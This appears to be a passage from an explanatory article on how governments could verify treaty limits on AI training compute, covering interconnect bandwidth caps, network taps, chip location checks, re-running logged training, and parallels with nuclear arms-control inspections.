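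Large training runs need much more communication between chips than inference does, so officials could prevent such runs by restricting the links. MIRI's researchers consider this one of the most promising options. Engineers would connect the chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables in person and with cameras, without reading the operator's code.

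Suppose each group can send ten megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. The operator wants to train a model with a trillion adjustable numbers across many groups, and each number needs a two-byte correction. One exchange of corrections would take:

1 trillion × 2 bytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

Ordinary training needs such an exchange at every step. Methods developed for decentralised training weaken the limit by compressing the corrections and exchanging them less often. With hundredfold compression, the same exchange would take 33 minutes, and each group could complete many steps between exchanges. Officials could tighten the limit, but that would obstruct lawful services that send images or video.

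A single group could also train a model without any outside link. 128 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need 62 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months for one of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty with a limit that low would need smaller groups or additional checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that would record traffic, without restricting it, where a data centre connects to the outside world. The tap would store a hash and a timestamp for everything that passes, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matches this record. The proposal does not cover whether the declared work is legal. A hidden training run might also send almost nothing out of the building until it finished.

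Baker and colleagues consider taps on the links between chips, which could reveal such a run while it was happening. But the traffic on these links contains sensitive details of the model, and both governments would have to examine the devices that record it. The strongest versions of these taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Checking where chips are

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. It signs the answer with its private key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

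maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Texas gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km and cannot be in Beijing. This test is precise enough to catch a chip smuggled to another continent, but not one moved to a secret site nearby. Someone who stole the chip's key could also make another computer answer in its place.

Location checks would work best for export controls and for treaties that require chips to stay at declared sites. They don't show who is using a chip or what it is being used for. MIRI's researchers prefer them to satellite navigation because a chip's owner can easily fake a GPS signal.

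### Re-running samples of declared work

The most direct way to check a company's account of its computing is to repeat some of the work. The company logs its code, data and settings and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors then re-run random segments of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the log is accurate, repeating the steps that followed one saved copy should produce the next.

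To rule out a banned training run, inspectors must account for so much chip time that too little remains for one. Alder, the imaginary company with 300,000 H100s, could perform this many operations in a year at 40% of peak speed:

300,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

The table gives the share of this total that a single banned run would take. Suppose Alder had hidden the run behind false entries. The last column gives the number of equally long segments inspectors would have to re-run for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

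| Size of the banned run | Share of Alder's yearly compute | Segments to re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.6% | About 110 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.026% | About 11,000 |

Re-running a hundred segments a year seems manageable, but 11,000 would be a large operation. The calculation also assumes that a false entry always fails the check. Baker and colleagues list guaranteeing this as an unsolved problem, because a company could design code and data to pass the check while doing something else. Chips can also give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation, which can make an honest log look wrong.

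Another difficulty is that companies often repeat operations during training to save memory. MIRI's researchers give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If Alder claimed this much repetition for all its work but did none, it could hide a third of its computing, enough for 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to check how Alder's code used the chips as well as whether it produced the declared model.

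### An inference site that doubles its power use

In practice, officials would combine remote and on-site evidence. Suppose Alder has another site with 100,000 H100s, which it has declared is used only for inference. Alder reports that half the chips are in use, and thermal images have regularly shown about half the chillers warm. One month, nearly all the chillers are warm, which suggests that the site's computers now use about 140 MW instead of 70 MW.

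The images are a reason to ask questions but do not prove a breach. Alder replies that a new product has doubled its number of customers. Officials can test this explanation without seeing any code. If Alder is telling the truth, traffic to and from the site should have grown, and the electricity meter should show no regular cycle. If both checks support Alder's account, officials might close the case, though a careful cheat could generate fake traffic and disguise the cycle.

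Suppose instead that traffic has hardly changed and the meter shows a cycle of about one second. Officials have grounds to send inspectors. They count the chips, compare the cables with the approved layout and watch the camera recordings. They then choose segments from that month's log to re-run. If Alder refuses to let them in, the treaty could treat the refusal as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can also presume that a government has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate.

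How quickly officials must act depends on the treaty's threshold. At 40% of peak speed, the extra 50,000 chips would need 58 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors who arrived within two weeks could still stop it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 14 hours, so inspectors could only establish what Alder had already done. To catch a run that short in time, officials would need meters that raise an alarm automatically.

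Alder could also have avoided suspicion by running all its chips from the start and later replacing some of the inference with training. Its chillers would have stayed just as warm, so satellites would have recorded no change. Remote monitoring therefore works best as an addition to permanent meters.

### What arms control did about the same problem

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, while discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and strategy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical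 calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

Negotiators could also limit an AI agreement to what they can check from a distance, but it would then include a moratorium on construction and no limit on training. If they instead agreed on a fixed number of inspections a year, false alarms could soon use them up. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the meter wrongly flagged 0.1% of sites a day. At that rate, 1,000 sites would produce one false alarm a day, and a yearly quota of seven inspections would run out in a week.

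In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements that required no inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each government would check the other by national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything, although neither had to change its usual construction practices. They also created a commission where either side could ask about suspicious activities.

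Satellites were enough to verify the Interim Agreement because it limited things they could count. A missile silo is large, stays in one place, takes a long time to build and has no civilian use. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile. The START treaty of 1991 did limit warheads, and it let inspectors examine selected missiles up close. Satellites can see a data centre as easily as a silo, but they cannot see the computation inside, just as they could not see the warheads, and that computation can change in seconds.

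Even when satellites find a forbidden structure, governments may disagree about its purpose. In 1983, American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The US government said it was a missile early-warning radar, which the ABM Treaty allowed only on the edge of a country's territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and did not admit the breach until 1989. During a similar six-year dispute, an AI developer could complete dozens of training runs.

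War on the Rocks describes research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that explains why some technologies are easier to verify than others. Missile silos are easy to recognise and are separate from civilian life. Biotechnology is neither, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI clusters fall in between, because they are easier to find than a biological laboratory, but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists and the armed forces.

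### Whether better verification exposes more secrets

The access that lets one government confirm another's compliance can also help the first in a future conflict. An inspector who checks a training run may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. War on the Rocks points out that the same information would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

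Reporting only totals would not fully protect a laboratory's secrets. A series of reports could reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments and, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, might reveal the timetable for its next model. Better AI would help inspectors detect breaches, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same data. A government would have to worry about what its rival could learn from stored data years later.

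START's negotiators solved a simpler version of this problem by letting the host country cover its warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. According to a War on the Rocks article, an AI agreement needs a similar way to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on.

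Several technologies might help show what a data centre is used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run a program both have approved without showing each other their data. A power meter that detects tampering could show how much energy a chip uses without revealing what the chip calculates. For the most sensitive work, rival governments could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme that combines some of these ideas. Simple hardware would monitor ordinary data centres, and a jointly verified centre would analyse the results.

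Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government. The UN board doubts that confidential computing is secure against every state. Each side would also have to examine the other's equipment for hidden weaknesses, and a neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies because it would handle both countries' secrets. The experts the board consulted disagree about whether hardware can verify an agreement between states. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

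Secrecy might be a smaller obstacle to a more modest agreement. Under one discussed in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance but would not have to limit them. This would reduce the risk of a surprise. But each government would still need to detect runs that the other had not announced, and a government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to announce its runs.

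### What is ready now

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. However, they expect verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even after five years.

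The sensor tests of 2026 are an early part of that effort. Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment and Kimpson's each used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The next useful step would be a trial at a working data centre, where one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it. Fist and colleagues recommended in August that the United States develop verification technology faster, so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements. In September, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed that Australia could provide the verification.

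David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments wanted to stop training before these tools were ready, they would probably have to shut data centres down and check them with inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one place. A shutdown would also cut off everyone who uses the AI models running there, but better verification could let those services resume while the ban on training continued.
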